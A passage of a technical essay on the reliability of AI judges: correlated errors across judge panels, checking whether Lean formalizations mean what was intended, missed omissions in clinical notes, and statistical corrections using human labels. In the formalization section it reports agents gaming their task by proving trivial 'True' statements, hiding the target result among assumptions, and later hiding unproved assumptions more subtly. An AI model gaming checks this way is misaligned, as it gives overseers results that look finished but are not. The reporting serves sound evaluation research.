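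| Pair of judges | Overlap in errors | Same wrong verdict when both were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B | 0.78 | 115 of 124 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B and Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.52 | 65 of 88 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 31B | 0.51 | 62 of 88 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 0.28 | 57 of 94 |

The two larger models, Qwen 27B and Gemma, mostly erred by being too strict. For example, one claim was that two named men had been sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but didn't name the men. Qwen 9B accepted the claim, as the human annotators had, while the larger models answered that there was not enough information. Pavlíček and colleagues point out that the prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim, so the larger models were arguably following it more closely than the annotators were. Some of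 the overlap between their errors is therefore a disagreement about the standard of proof, and a clearer instruction might remove it. Adding a model from a third family wouldn't necessarily help, because it could interpret the instruction in the same way. Nemotron's errors overlapped least with those of Qwen 9B, but mainly because Nemotron made many more of them. It was right on only 99 claims, compared with 186 for Qwen 9B.

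The researchers also built a procedure in which Qwen 27B proposed quotations as evidence and either Qwen 27B again or Gemma audited them. Among claims that Qwen 27B alone had gotten wrong and on which the procedure reached a decision, that decision was wrong in 24 of 52 cases with the Qwen auditor and 32 of 59 with Gemma. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that an auditor from another family catches more of the proposer's mistakes.

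The small Qwen model was the most useful auditor of the large Qwen judge. When its decisions replaced the large judge's verdicts, the number of correct verdicts rose from 156 to 186, a gain of ten percentage points. The two models differed in how readily they reached a decision, so they made different errors despite belonging to the same family. However, the small model also got 186 verdicts correct as the only judge, so using both models was no more accurate than using the small one alone.

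*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from a dozen companies on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 90.5%, and three other models also beat the vote. The average model scored 74.6%, so the vote was still better than picking a model at random.

When models failed on a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues take this as evidence of shared misconceptions. They are probably right, but the figure may overstate the evidence. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, then a question that only one model missed scores 100%. The study also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and concludes that the models collectively knew the answers. But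 if fifteen models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on about 98.7% of the questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

The models clustered by ability more than by company. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, gave answers closer to Gemini's than to those of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But this comparison included correct answers, and strong models agree with each other partly because they are right. The five questions that every model missed are better evidence of shared error. One required a document the models had not received, one was ambiguous, one depended on a disputed legal doctrine, and the other two had "both" or "none" as the right answer. At least the first three misses reflect the questions as much as the models.

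### Choosing a panel for its differences

The company that made a judge is a poor guide to its errors, so an evaluator with labelled items can pick judges by their actual mistakes. Li, Yu and Li tried this with panels of five and seven judges, starting with the most accurate models and replacing at most two. This raised a measure of the panel's diversity by 25–56% and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The removed models ranked between first and sixth for individual accuracy, and their replacements ranked between fifteenth and thirty-second. A weaker judge that makes different mistakes can therefore add more to a panel than a strong one that makes the same mistakes as another strong member.

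The gains in accuracy are small, and the search needed gold labels for every candidate panel. Li, Yu and Li accepted only swaps that improved accuracy as well as diversity, so the new members brought more than diversity. They show separately that a panel can become more diverse while its average verdict moves further from people's, so disagreement alone isn't enough reason to choose a set of judges.

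### How to measure independence

A test of independence has to rule out other reasons judges' errors might coincide. Its gold labels must not come from a language model, and ideally come from mistakes the researchers planted or results a program can check. It should count wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers separately, as Zhou and Lin did, because an evaluator who relies on unanimous approval needs to know about the wrong acceptances. If it compares same-family pairs of judges with cross-family pairs, it should match the pairs for accuracy, because accurate models' errors overlap more regardless of who made the models.

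Shared difficulty is harder to remove. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimates a separate baseline for each question. For each pair of models, it uses all the other models to calculate how often two wrong answers to that question match, then tests whether the pair's wrong answers match more often. Unlike Goel and colleagues' measure, this corrects for tempting wrong options. But the baseline also absorbs any misconception that language models have in common. If every model gives the incorrect schoolbook explanation of lift, no pair will match more often than the baseline, but a panel of these models would still be wrong. A better baseline for a panel is the overlap in errors among people with similar accuracy on the same items, which would show how much overlap the questions alone produce.

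Evaluators without labels can still detect some shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues give each judge two statements, in separate requests, exactly one of which must be true. For the wing, these could be "the air above the wing reaches the back edge before the air below" and "the air above the wing does not reach the back edge before the air below". A judge that accepts both is wrong about one, and if two judges accept both, they share an error. The rate at which two judges both accept the pair is therefore a minimum for their rate of shared errors. The true rate can be much higher, because judges that have all learned the schoolbook account will accept the false statement and reject the true one, and the test does not detect that error.

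The test should also count unanimous errors directly, since pairwise correlations can understate them. A few hundred wrong answers can be enough to reveal a problem, but ruling one out takes far more. Suppose three good judges each accept 5% of wrong answers. If they err independently, all three accept 0.0125%. If they effectively share one vote on 39% of items, all three accept about 2%, or about six in a test of 300 wrong answers. An evaluator who sees six unanimous errors can be sure that the judges are not independent. If there are none, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%, which is still 80 times what independence predicts. Lowering that limit to 0.0125% would take about 24,000 wrong answers with no unanimous errors.

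## Can judges decide whether a formal statement means what was intended?

Lean can check a proof but not whether the theorem means what was intended, so people or judges have to decide that. An answer key doesn't fully settle the question, because the key would be another formal statement whose meaning somebody would have to check.

### What the proof checker leaves open

Suppose a mathematician wants to state a result about every positive whole number *n*, but types the inequality sign the wrong way round. Lean might then receive this:

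`theorem slip (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : n = n + 1`

In words, every natural number *n* below 0 equals *n* + 1. The theorem has a one-line proof:

1. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and its library contains a proof that none of them is below 0.
2. The assumption `h` puts *n* below 0, which contradicts that fact.
3. Anything follows from a contradiction, including *n* = *n* + 1.

The same proof would work for any other conclusion. Lean correctly accepts it because the theorem covers only natural numbers below 0, and there are none. Logicians call such a theorem *vacuous*.

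Even a careful reader can miss other errors. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example *n* − *m* + *m* = *n*. The formula is true in ordinary arithmetic, but subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 0 − 1 + 1 equals 1 rather than 0. The formula needs the assumption that *m* is no larger than *n*.

Language models often write Lean statements that compile but don't mean what was intended. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 systems on translating 771 theorems and their proofs into Lean, with four attempts at each. Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 produced at least one version that compiled for 92.2% of the theorems, but a complete and semantically correct one for only 41.9%. Adding the paper's own system as a specialist helper raised these figures to 100% and 79.8%.

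Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, looked at how the meaning goes astray. They had agents translate a textbook on numerical methods, a subject that Mathlib, Lean's community library, hardly covers. Their version had no unproved gaps, yet a judge found that 42% of its statements diverged from the book. When two of the researchers checked a sample, three patterns recurred:

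- The Lean covered part of a statement. One definition in the book introduces three quantities, and the Lean version defined one.
- The Lean added an assumption, such as a bound on the size of a matrix, that the book doesn't make.
- The Lean covered fewer cases. The book proves a result for matrices of every size, and the agents proved it separately for sizes 1 to 7.

Agents under pressure to finish also avoid doing the task as intended. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoformBot, which uses thousands of agents to translate textbooks into formal mathematics. Its instructions forbid agents to replace a theorem with the statement "True", which has a trivial proof, or to hide the result to be proved among the assumptions of a new definition. Stricter reviewing reduced this, but the agents then hid unproved assumptions in subtler places.

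### How the judging designs work

The usual remedy is back-translation. In Meek and colleagues' audit it goes as follows:

1. A program extracts the Lean statement and discards the proof.
2. DeepSeek-V4-Pro turns the statement into ordinary language without seeing the textbook.
3. A judge from another model family, gpt-oss-120b, compares the result with the textbook. It answers two questions: does the back-translation imply the book's statement, and does the book's statement imply the back-translation?
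4. A fixed rule turns the answers into a verdict. Two yeses mean "faithful". If only the back-translation implies the book's statement, the Lean is "stronger", which is acceptable. If the back-translation doesn't imply the book's statement, the verdict is normally "different".

For the mistyped theorem, step 2 should produce "for every natural number *n* below 0, …". That implies nothing about positive numbers, so the verdict is "different". The two questions also help judges avoid the common mistake of treating an extra assumption as extra rigour. An extra assumption makes a theorem weaker because the theorem then covers fewer cases.

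The translator does not see the book, for much the same reason that a judge gets a clean context. If it had read the book, it might repeat the book's statement instead of translating the Lean. Hiding the book may not be enough, because the Lean can also contain hints. Even without comments, the translator would know from a declaration named `sperner_theorem` which famous result to expect.

Back-translation can also lose the detail that matters. A translator might render *n* − *m* + *m* = *n* as "taking away *m* and adding it back gives *n*", and a judge would pass that because it is true of ordinary subtraction. The other designs therefore also compare the Lean directly with the source.

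Soltani Moakhar and colleagues run four checks on each statement. In the two blind checks, an agent back-translates the Lean and compares the result with the original. In the two direct checks, an agent compares the Lean itself with the original. Each pair uses different models. Another judge then decides whether each flagged discrepancy is real, and one confirmed error is enough to reject the statement. The judge's review limits false alarms, but it can't catch an error that all four checks missed.

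New definitions get an additional test, in which an agent lists well-known properties that the defined object ought to have and a prover tries to prove them in Lean. If the definition of a graph were wrong, the prover would probably fail to prove some elementary fact about graphs. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues compare these *auxiliary lemmas* to unit tests. Like unit tests, they can miss errors, because a definition can satisfy every property on the list and still be wrong in some other way.

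Most evaluators have no existing formal version to compare against, but Jana and colleagues had one in Mizar, an older proof language, for 700 of their 771 theorems. Two judges each compared the Lean translation with the Mizar version, and a back-translation of the Lean with the English source. A candidate passed only if all four verdicts were favourable. A model had translated the English from Mizar, so an error in the English could make a Lean translation that was faithful to it fail the comparison with Mizar.

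Requiring four approvals makes a wrong acceptance less likely and a wrong rejection more likely. If each verdict wrongly passed 20% of bad statements, independently of the others, all four would pass only 0.16%. If each wrongly rejected 5% of good statements, the four together would reject 18.5%. The protection against wrong acceptances is weaker when the judges share misreadings, and four verdicts from two models may be equivalent to far fewer than four independent ones.

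### How often the judges are right

Che and colleagues tested a judge, Qwen3.5-122B, on statements that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Most were model-written translations of textbook exercises. A smaller set came from graduate-level mathematics, and 57 were artificial examples, many with a planted fault. The judge was right on 84.5% of the 1,487 statements for which it gave a readable verdict.

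They also tried mechanical tests in Lean. One searches for a counterexample to the statement. Another replaces the conclusion with "False" and tries to prove the new statement. If the proof succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other and the theorem is vacuous, as in the example with *n* below 0. A third removes each assumption in turn to check whether the theorem holds without it.

| Statements | Flagged by the judge | Of these, unfaithful | Flagged by the mechanical tests | Of these, unfaithful |
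|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook exercises | 799 | 90.5% | 69 | 92.8% |
| Graduate level | 78 | 51.3% | 8 | 87.5% |
| Artificial examples | 29 | 100% | 8 | 50.0% |

On graduate-level mathematics, the judge was right about only 40 of the 78 statements it flagged. A lower share of unfaithful statements in that set could explain only part of this drop, because the judge also wrongly flagged a larger share of the faithful ones. It passed the other 65 of the 143 statements it judged. Even if all 65 were faithful, it wrongly flagged 38 of 103 faithful statements, so its false-alarm rate was at least 37%. The published figures imply a rate of about 20% across the whole collection.

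The mechanical tests were more reliable when they flagged something, but they found only 8% of the unfaithful statements. Most unfaithful statements are true and consistent but don't say what was intended, so no counterexample exists. Adding the tests to a judge does help a little. When Che and colleagues let counterexamples and contradictory assumptions overrule the judge, seven verdicts changed, five of them for the better. The human labels may have been wrong in the other two cases, where people had marked two translations of an exercise as faithful although both were false at *n* = 0.

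Meek and colleagues checked their direct judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 20 statements from their own translation. Two of them regraded ten statements it had passed and ten it had called different, and agreed with it on all of the first ten and eight of the second. This is encouraging, but a judge that is wrong about a quarter of the statements it passes could still get ten out of ten right by chance.

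Both disagreements involved Lean conventions. In the book, a matrix is stable if *some* constant bounds all its powers. The Lean definition takes the constant as an input, and a user can express the book's meaning by writing "there exists a constant such that …". Mathlib definitions often take this form. The judge treated the input as an additional assumption and marked the definition as different from the book's.

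Their audit also covered two other large projects. The direct and back-translation verdicts agreed on 72.6% of statements in the numerical analysis book, 74.7% in M2F and 78.4% in RepoProver. Meek and colleagues take this as evidence that the divergences they found aren't specific to one judge. But both methods pass most statements, so they would often agree by chance. From the published pass rates, I calculate a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.43, 0.33 and 0.28, respectively. The two methods also weren't fully independent, since DeepSeek served as both the direct judge and the back-translator. If it misread a piece of Lean, the same error could affect both verdicts.

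### A formal reference makes the question easier

Judges agree much more when they can compare one formal statement with another. In *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave models part of a real Lean project and a passage from the paper behind it, and asked for the next definition or theorem. GPT-5.6 Sol and gpt-oss-120b then gave each of 9,022 candidates two scores, one for stating the passage correctly and one for matching the Lean that the project's authors had written.

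| Comparison | Agreement between the judges | Cohen's kappa | Passed by GPT-5.6 Sol | Passed by gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the project's Lean | 94.0% | 0.84 | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| With the paper's text | 83.2% | 0.57 | 30.0% | 22.7% |

A formal statement can be a fair reading of a passage without matching the project's own lemma. One passage mentions only "elementary log-factorial bounds". The project's lemma bounds (2*k*)! for *k* of at least 1, while a candidate proved the more general fact that *n*! is at most *n*ⁿ. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the candidate's statement as a fair reading of the passage but rejected it as a match for the project's lemma, and both verdicts seem right.

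A paper may also state an assumption once at the start of a chapter and never repeat it, so a candidate that omits the assumption can match the passage and still be the wrong theorem. Khaitan and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol gave such candidates full marks when grading against the text, and they treat the comparison with the project's Lean as the more reliable measure.

Khaitan and colleagues found no sign that gpt-oss-120b, which was both a judge and a candidate, favoured itself. When GPT-5.6 Sol replaced it as judge, gpt-oss-120b's score against the text rose by 8.4 points, while the increases across all the models ranged from 3.5 to 9.2. If it had favoured itself, its score should have risen less than the others. But both judges come from OpenAI, so this comparison would miss a preference they shared. High agreement doesn't prove that the verdicts were accurate either, and they read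 only a sample of them.

A reference helps most when a program can compare the candidate with it. While training their system, Jana and colleagues had Lean try to prove that the candidate implies the reference and that the reference implies the candidate. If both proofs succeed, the statements are equivalent, and no judge is needed to compare them. If an attempt fails, the statements may still be equivalent, because the proof may be too hard for the automatic tactics. Someone still has to check that the reference means the same thing as the source.

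### When a wrong rejection does damage

Many systems use judges to improve a translation as well as to grade it. If a judge flags a problem, the model revises the statement and submits it again. A false alarm therefore wastes a review and may also lead the model to change a statement that was already right.

*Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026) divides faithfulness into parts that a judge can check separately: whether each symbol stands for the right concept, whether each formal statement matches its sentence, and whether every claim in the source appears. A fourth check tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises. The system returns the first version that passes every check.

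Suppose the existing checks let through a correct version for a share *c* of problems and an incorrect one for a share *w*. Someone adds another check, which rejects a share *f* of those correct versions and misses a share *m* of the incorrect ones. If the sequence of drafts stays the same, the new share of problems that end with an incorrect version lies between

*m* × *w* and *w* + *c* × *f*.

With *c* = 60%, *w* = 20%, *f* = 10% and *m* = 30%, the result lies between 6% and 26%, so a check that catches 70% of the errors could in principle make the system worse. The upper limit applies if the new check rejects a correct draft and a later, incorrect draft passes every check. A check that never rejects correct work can't increase the share of errors.

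They also traced how revision damages a correct translation. It starts with a false rejection. The revision then changes the meaning, and the change survives because no check covers it, the relevant judges miss it, or the system selects the new version for being closer to code that Lean accepts. In their experiments, a rule that put Lean's acceptance first kept changes of meaning that the judges had already flagged.

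Their tests used two mathematical and two general reasoning datasets, and the damage they traced followed these routes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote all the drafts and also gave the final verdict on faithfulness, so the measured rates may include some self-preference. The limits above follow from the algebra and don't depend on the choice of judge.

AutoformBot uses three judges to score each statement from 0 to 5, one for faithfulness, one for the integrity of the proof and one for the quality of the code. The statement needs at least 3 from each. A faithfulness score of 3 allows only superficial differences, and a missing conclusion limits the score to 2. The same limit applies if the judge calls a discrepancy "significant" in its explanation, so a judge can't describe a serious fault and still pass the statement. The judges can also trace everything a statement depends on to find unproved assumptions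 several steps away.

Of 4,007 target statements in 26 textbooks, 2,855 passed. Professional mathematicians reviewed the translation of one book, on algebraic combinatorics, and approved most of it, but found that "the hardest statements are not formalized faithfully". Two of the last results relied on added axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. One lemma also assumed a formula that should have been proved.

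The same review found a departure from the book that corrected an error. As printed, a theorem about numbers of absolute value one is false, and (3 + 4*i*)/5 is a counterexample. The Lean version adds the missing condition. A judge that compared it strictly with the text would have to report an extra assumption, while a mathematician would say that it states what the author intended. The judge can't tell from the text alone which standard to apply.

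### Reading only the final theorem

A good reply to these worries about judges is that nobody has to establish the meaning of every statement in a long formal proof. A person reads the final theorem and the definitions it uses, and Lean checks everything in between.

Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is the best example. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* (2026) describes how a team of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days. The proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, and people wrote only the line that states the goal.

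A mathematician could not read 13 million lines, and doesn't need to, because misstating an intermediate theorem cannot change the final one. If an agent had misstated an intermediate theorem, either its proof would have failed or the agent would have proved a different, true theorem. In the second case, Lean would have rejected the next step unless it still followed. The agents reviewed one another's intermediate statements and caught several false ones early, which saved work, but the proof's validity doesn't depend on those reviews.

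Three further checks rule out the obvious loopholes. According to Anthropic, the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it relies on no added assumptions. A separate program confirmed that the final statement matches the one already in Mathlib. A second external checker also checked the proof. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a community project to formalize the theorem, said the result proves it "with no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics".

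The reply works here because the statement needs only whole numbers, addition and powers, and Mathlib already had a human-written version. In several other situations it fails, or at least takes much more work.

The most common problem is a theorem that depends on new definitions. The combinatorics book contains a theorem about eigenvalues. A number λ is an eigenvalue of a matrix *A* if some nonzero vector *v* satisfies *Av* = λ*v*. The reviewers found that the Lean definition of an eigenvector omitted the requirement that *v* be nonzero. The zero vector satisfies the equation for every λ, so a theorem stating only that a certain number has an eigenvector would be true of all numbers. Someone who read only the theorem and trusted the word "eigenvector" would miss this. Checking the final statement therefore requires reading its definitions, and the definitions those use, down to ones that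 others have already examined. In research mathematics, that can be a lot of new material.

Added axioms also need to be read. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues translated the main theorems of seven research papers, and for five of them admitted established results from earlier work as axioms. This is reasonable, since referees don't normally re-prove the results a paper cites. But each axiom is a formal statement that Lean accepts without proof, so if it misstates the earlier result, anything proved from it may be worthless.

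A textbook or a library has no single final theorem. People will use its statements separately, so someone has to establish that each one means what was intended. For AutoformBot's 26 books, that would mean checking more than 4,000 statements.

Finally, definitions change after someone has read them. Che and colleagues give the example of a function that clamps a number *x* between a lower and an upper limit. Someone rewrites it to apply the limits in the opposite order. The results are the same whenever the lower limit is below the upper one, but with a lower limit of 5, an upper limit of 0 and *x* = 7, the old version gives 5 and the new one gives 0. Every proof in the file still compiles, and no theorem's text has changed. In this case the theorems are still the ones the reviewer wanted, but someone has to review them again to establish that.

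The program ProofPatch records each approval with a fingerprint of the statement and every project definition it depends on, and flags the statement for a new review if any of them changes in substance. In a test on 229 pairs of successive Mathlib revisions, with a hypothetical approval attached to each of 12,898 theorems, it flagged 118 for review. In 78 of those cases the text of the theorem was identical, so comparing the text alone would have missed the change. ProofPatch can't determine whether the first approval was right, but it can show when that approval may be out of date.

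### Missing information outside mathematics

The definition of an eigenvector omitted the word "nonzero", and the numerical analysis book's definition omitted two of the three quantities. Judges have particular trouble with omissions like these outside mathematics, where no proof checker can help.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied notes of conversations between doctors and patients. They built pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. In 293 pairs, the faulty note left out a fact established in the conversation. In the other 202, it contained something added or altered. A judge read the transcript and scored each note separately. They measured how often the judge scored the faulty note lower than the correct one, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.5.

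Fox and colleagues tried eight judge designs. The designs differed in whether the judge looked only for unsupported claims or also for missing facts, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score, and whether it voted once or eight times. They scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. On single notes, the best design for omissions flagged 8.3% of notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

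Using a judge from a different model family, Gemini, didn't fix the weakness on omissions. Two of the designs scored 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content with this judge, but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. The judge did flag about a fifth of the individual notes that had missing facts, with few false alarms.

Fox and colleagues' explanation is that a missing fact leaves the judge no text to examine. They therefore had the judge list the facts in the transcript, then check whether the note contained each one. A pipeline that did this in separate steps detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones. A single long prompt with the same procedure detected 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. The prompt alone was not enough, because it scored only 0.55 on omissions when the judge had no room to reason before answering.

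The same approach makes sense for formal statements. One of Xu and colleagues' checks goes through the claims in the source and looks for each in the Lean code, which gives the judge a specific question about every part of a definition. Nobody has shown that mathematical judges miss omissions as often as clinical ones do, and omissions may be easier to spot in a theorem because it is much shorter than a consultation.

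Even with a list, the clinical judges missed most omissions. They did worst when a fact was missing from its proper place in a note but appeared elsewhere. In one example, every judge passed a note in which a critical finding no longer appeared in the physical examination section but was still cited in the doctor's conclusion.

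## What human labels can correct, and what happens when people disagree

An evaluator can correct for mistakes like the missed omissions by measuring how often they happen. People label a small sample of the answers, and the evaluator uses those labels to adjust the judge's score on the rest. The correction applies to averages over many answers, so it doesn't show which verdicts were wrong. It also assumes that the human labels are right.

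### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose a model has answered 2,200 questions. A judge grades every answer, and people label 200 of them, chosen at random.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, according to people | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Wrong, according to people | 20 | 60 | 80 |

The judge passes 20 of the 80 wrong answers, a false accept rate of 25%, and fails 12 of the 120 right answers, a false reject rate of 10%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates a judge's error rates in the same way, from a small labelled set. The judge passes 1,320 of the 2,000 unlabelled answers, or 66%.

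If *θ* is the share of answers that are really right, the expected pass rate, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) sets out, is

pass rate = *θ* × (1 − false reject rate) + (1 − *θ*) × false accept rate

Solving for *θ* gives what statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

*θ* = (pass rate − false accept rate) / (1 − false reject rate − false accept rate)

Here that is (0.66 − 0.25) / 0.65, or 63.1%.

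This judge overrates models that are right less than 71% of the time and underrates models that are right more often. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives this threshold as the accuracy at which the two kinds of error cancel out, here 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.10). A model that is right 50% of the time would score 57.5%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 83.5%, so a real gap of 40 points would look like 26.

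The Rogan–Gladen figure is less precise than an estimate from the 200 human labels alone. The labels give an estimate of 60% with a 95% margin of about 6.8 points, while the corrected figure has a margin of about 8.1 points, so the evaluator would have done better to ignore the judge. The correction uses the labels only to estimate the judge's two error rates, discards what they show about the model's accuracy, and then divides every sampling error by 0.65. Weaker judges make the margin much wider. In simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found Rogan–Gladen intervals about ten times as wide as those of the best methods.

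One of the better methods is *prediction-powered inference*, which subtracts the judge's average error from its average score. On the labelled answers, the judge passed 128 and people passed 120, so the judge's pass rate was four percentage points too high. Subtracting that from the judge's average score of 66% gives 62%. A refined version takes a weighted average of this figure and the human-only estimate, with weights that minimise the margin of error.

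| Method | Estimate | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 66.0% | 2.1, but around a biased figure |
| Human labels alone | 60.0% | 6.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 63.1% | 8.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 62.0% | 5.9 |
| Weighted version | 61.2% | 5.3 |

With the weighted version, the judge's 2,000 verdicts improve the estimate about as much as 133 more human labels would.

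### Error rates for each judge and model

A judge's error rates can differ between candidates, so an evaluator can't measure them once and apply them to all. In Xie and Wang's test, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 18.0% of its own family's wrong proof steps but only 8.4% of other families'. If it also passes 90% of right steps from any model, and 60% of a Claude model's steps are right, it will pass 61.2% of that model's steps. Correcting that figure with the 18.0% rate gives the true 60%, but correcting it with the 8.4% rate gives 64.7%, which removes none of the favouritism. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* also lets the rates differ between groups of answers, because a judge may be reliable on one kind and poor on another.

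The rates also differ between models when the judge isn't biased towards any of them. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge can even reverse a ranking. For example, a judge might be able to answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, while Model A gets the same 80 and 5 more right, and Model B gets the same 80 and 15 more right. If the judge uses its own answers as the key, it marks A wrong on the 5 extra questions and B wrong on the 15. It marks both models' wrong answers as correct because they match its own. A therefore scores 95 instead of 85, and B scores 85 instead of 95. In a test on real models, using Llama 3 70B's answers as the key changed the order of ten leading models considerably, although Llama had answered 79% of the questions correctly.

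A judge that agrees with people on most answers can still rank two models in the wrong order. If a judge agrees with the gold labels on a share *r* of answers, its score for a model can be off by as much as 1 − *r* in either direction. Agreement alone therefore guarantees the order of two models only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − *r*), which is 30 points for a judge with 85% agreement. That is the worst case, but in practice too, every judge tested in *The Progress Illusion*, by Xu, Gaur and colleagues, had a low correlation with human judgments when the models it compared were close in ability.

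### Why a judge no better than the model saves at most half the labels

Labelling a fresh sample for every model is expensive, and there is a limit to how much of that work a judge can save. Let *s* be 1 when an answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, let *s̃* be 1 when the judge passes it and 0 when it doesn't, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the two. Dorner and colleagues proved that, however many verdicts the judge gives, no unbiased correction can make *n* human labels worth more than

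*n* / (1 − *ρ*²)

labels used alone. In the example above, *ρ*² is 0.44, so the 200 labels could never be worth more than about 357.

Their main theorem limits *ρ* when the judge is no better than the model it grades. Write *b* for the model's true score and *a* for the share of answers on which the judge agrees with the gold label. Then

if 0.5 ≤ *a* ≤ *b*, then *ρ*² ≤ 0.5

and *n* labels are worth at most 2*n*.

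This is because a strong model makes few mistakes, and a judge no better than the model makes at least as many. Suppose the model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge agrees with the gold labels on 90. At best, the judge fails all ten wrong answers and also ten right ones. Half of its rejections are then false alarms, and only a person can tell which half, but the labels are still worth 1.8 times as much with the judge as without it. At worst, the judge passes every answer, so it still agrees with the gold labels 90% of the time but adds no information.

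The theorem applies when answers are scored right or wrong, the labelled answers are a random sample, and the correction stays unbiased whatever the judge's error rates are. It measures the judge's ability by its agreement with the gold labels, so comparing that agreement with the model's score makes sense only where judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. For prediction-powered inference, the limit still holds if the judge gives a probability instead of a verdict.

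The limit is looser when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes a fraction *ε* as many mistakes as the model, each human label can replace up to 2/*ε* labels used without a judge. For a judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes, that is up to eight labels. An evaluator may therefore save more labels by making the judge's task easier, for example with a checked reference answer, than by collecting more verdicts.

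In experiments by Dorner and colleagues on a general-knowledge test and on MT-Bench, yes-or-no verdicts doubled the value of the human labels only when leading models of 2024 graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The gain was often much smaller, even when the judge was stronger than the model it graded.

### Why a panel can't find its own shared errors

Adding judges doesn't remove the need for labels, because a panel's scores can't reveal an error that all its members share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this by treating each judge's score as the candidate's quality plus an error, after allowing for the judge's strictness. If the true quality is lower by some amount and every judge's error is higher by the same amount, the scores don't change. The two drafts about the wing show what this means, here with three judges who all give the same scores:

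| | P's draft | Q's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Score from every judge | 8 | 6 |
| True quality, if the judges are right | 8 | 6 |
| True quality, if all three believe the schoolbook error | 5 | 9 |

Nothing in the first row favours either explanation.

Disagreement between judges can also be a poor guide to accuracy. Suppose each judge's error has a shared part with variance *C* and an individual part with variance *U*. The average of *J* judges then has an error variance of *C* + *U*/*J*, while the expected disagreement among them is *U* × (*J* − 1)/*J*, which doesn't depend on *C*. A panel of four with *C* = 1 and *U* = 1 has an error variance of 1.25 and a disagreement of 0.75. Another panel of four with *C* = 0 and *U* = 4 has four times the disagreement, at 3, but is slightly more accurate, with an error variance of 1.

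Gorbett and colleagues' contradiction test for true-or-false verdicts has the same limit, because it can't detect errors that both judges make consistently. On three of their datasets, 8–37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the test could establish only 2–11% without labels.

Labels helped the researchers find more of the false claims that both models accepted. They trained a classifier on the two models' internal activity to rank these shared claims by how likely they were to be false. In the top tenth of the ranking, 31–48% of the claims were false, compared with 5–18% of claims picked at random. The classifier worked much less well on unfamiliar datasets, where its AUROC fell from 0.82 to about 0.65 (0.5 is chance). It also needs access to the models' internals, which rules out most commercial judges.

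An *anchor* is Afrin and Shihab's term for an estimate of quality from outside the panel, such as a human label or the result of a program. One anchor is enough to expose an error the judges share, but an unreliable anchor can make them seem to share an error when they don't. If a human grader marks a draft two points too low, all three judges will look two points too generous. Two anchors with unrelated errors solve this. The evaluator calculates the judges' errors against each anchor and then measures how the two sets of errors vary together. On average, this cancels out the anchors' own errors.

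Such anchors are hard to find. When Afrin and Shihab compared two models as anchors, the models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. They also tried to use the two-anchor method to guarantee a limit on a panel's error. With 80 pairs of answers the limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs.

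### Modelling what the judges share

Without an anchor, an evaluator can separate quality from shared error only by assuming something about how the two behave. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, assume that quality is the strongest influence the judges have in common. For judges that give scores, their method works roughly as follows:

1. Measure how the judges' scores vary together across many items.
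2. Separate links between particular judges from broad influences that affect many judges at once.
3. Treat the strongest broad influence as quality and the others as biases, such as a taste for length.
4. Weight the judges' scores by how strongly they follow the quality influence.

A second version, for yes-or-no verdicts and preferences, sorts the judges into three groups whose scores seem unrelated once quality and bias are accounted for. It then works out quality from the pattern of scores across the three groups.

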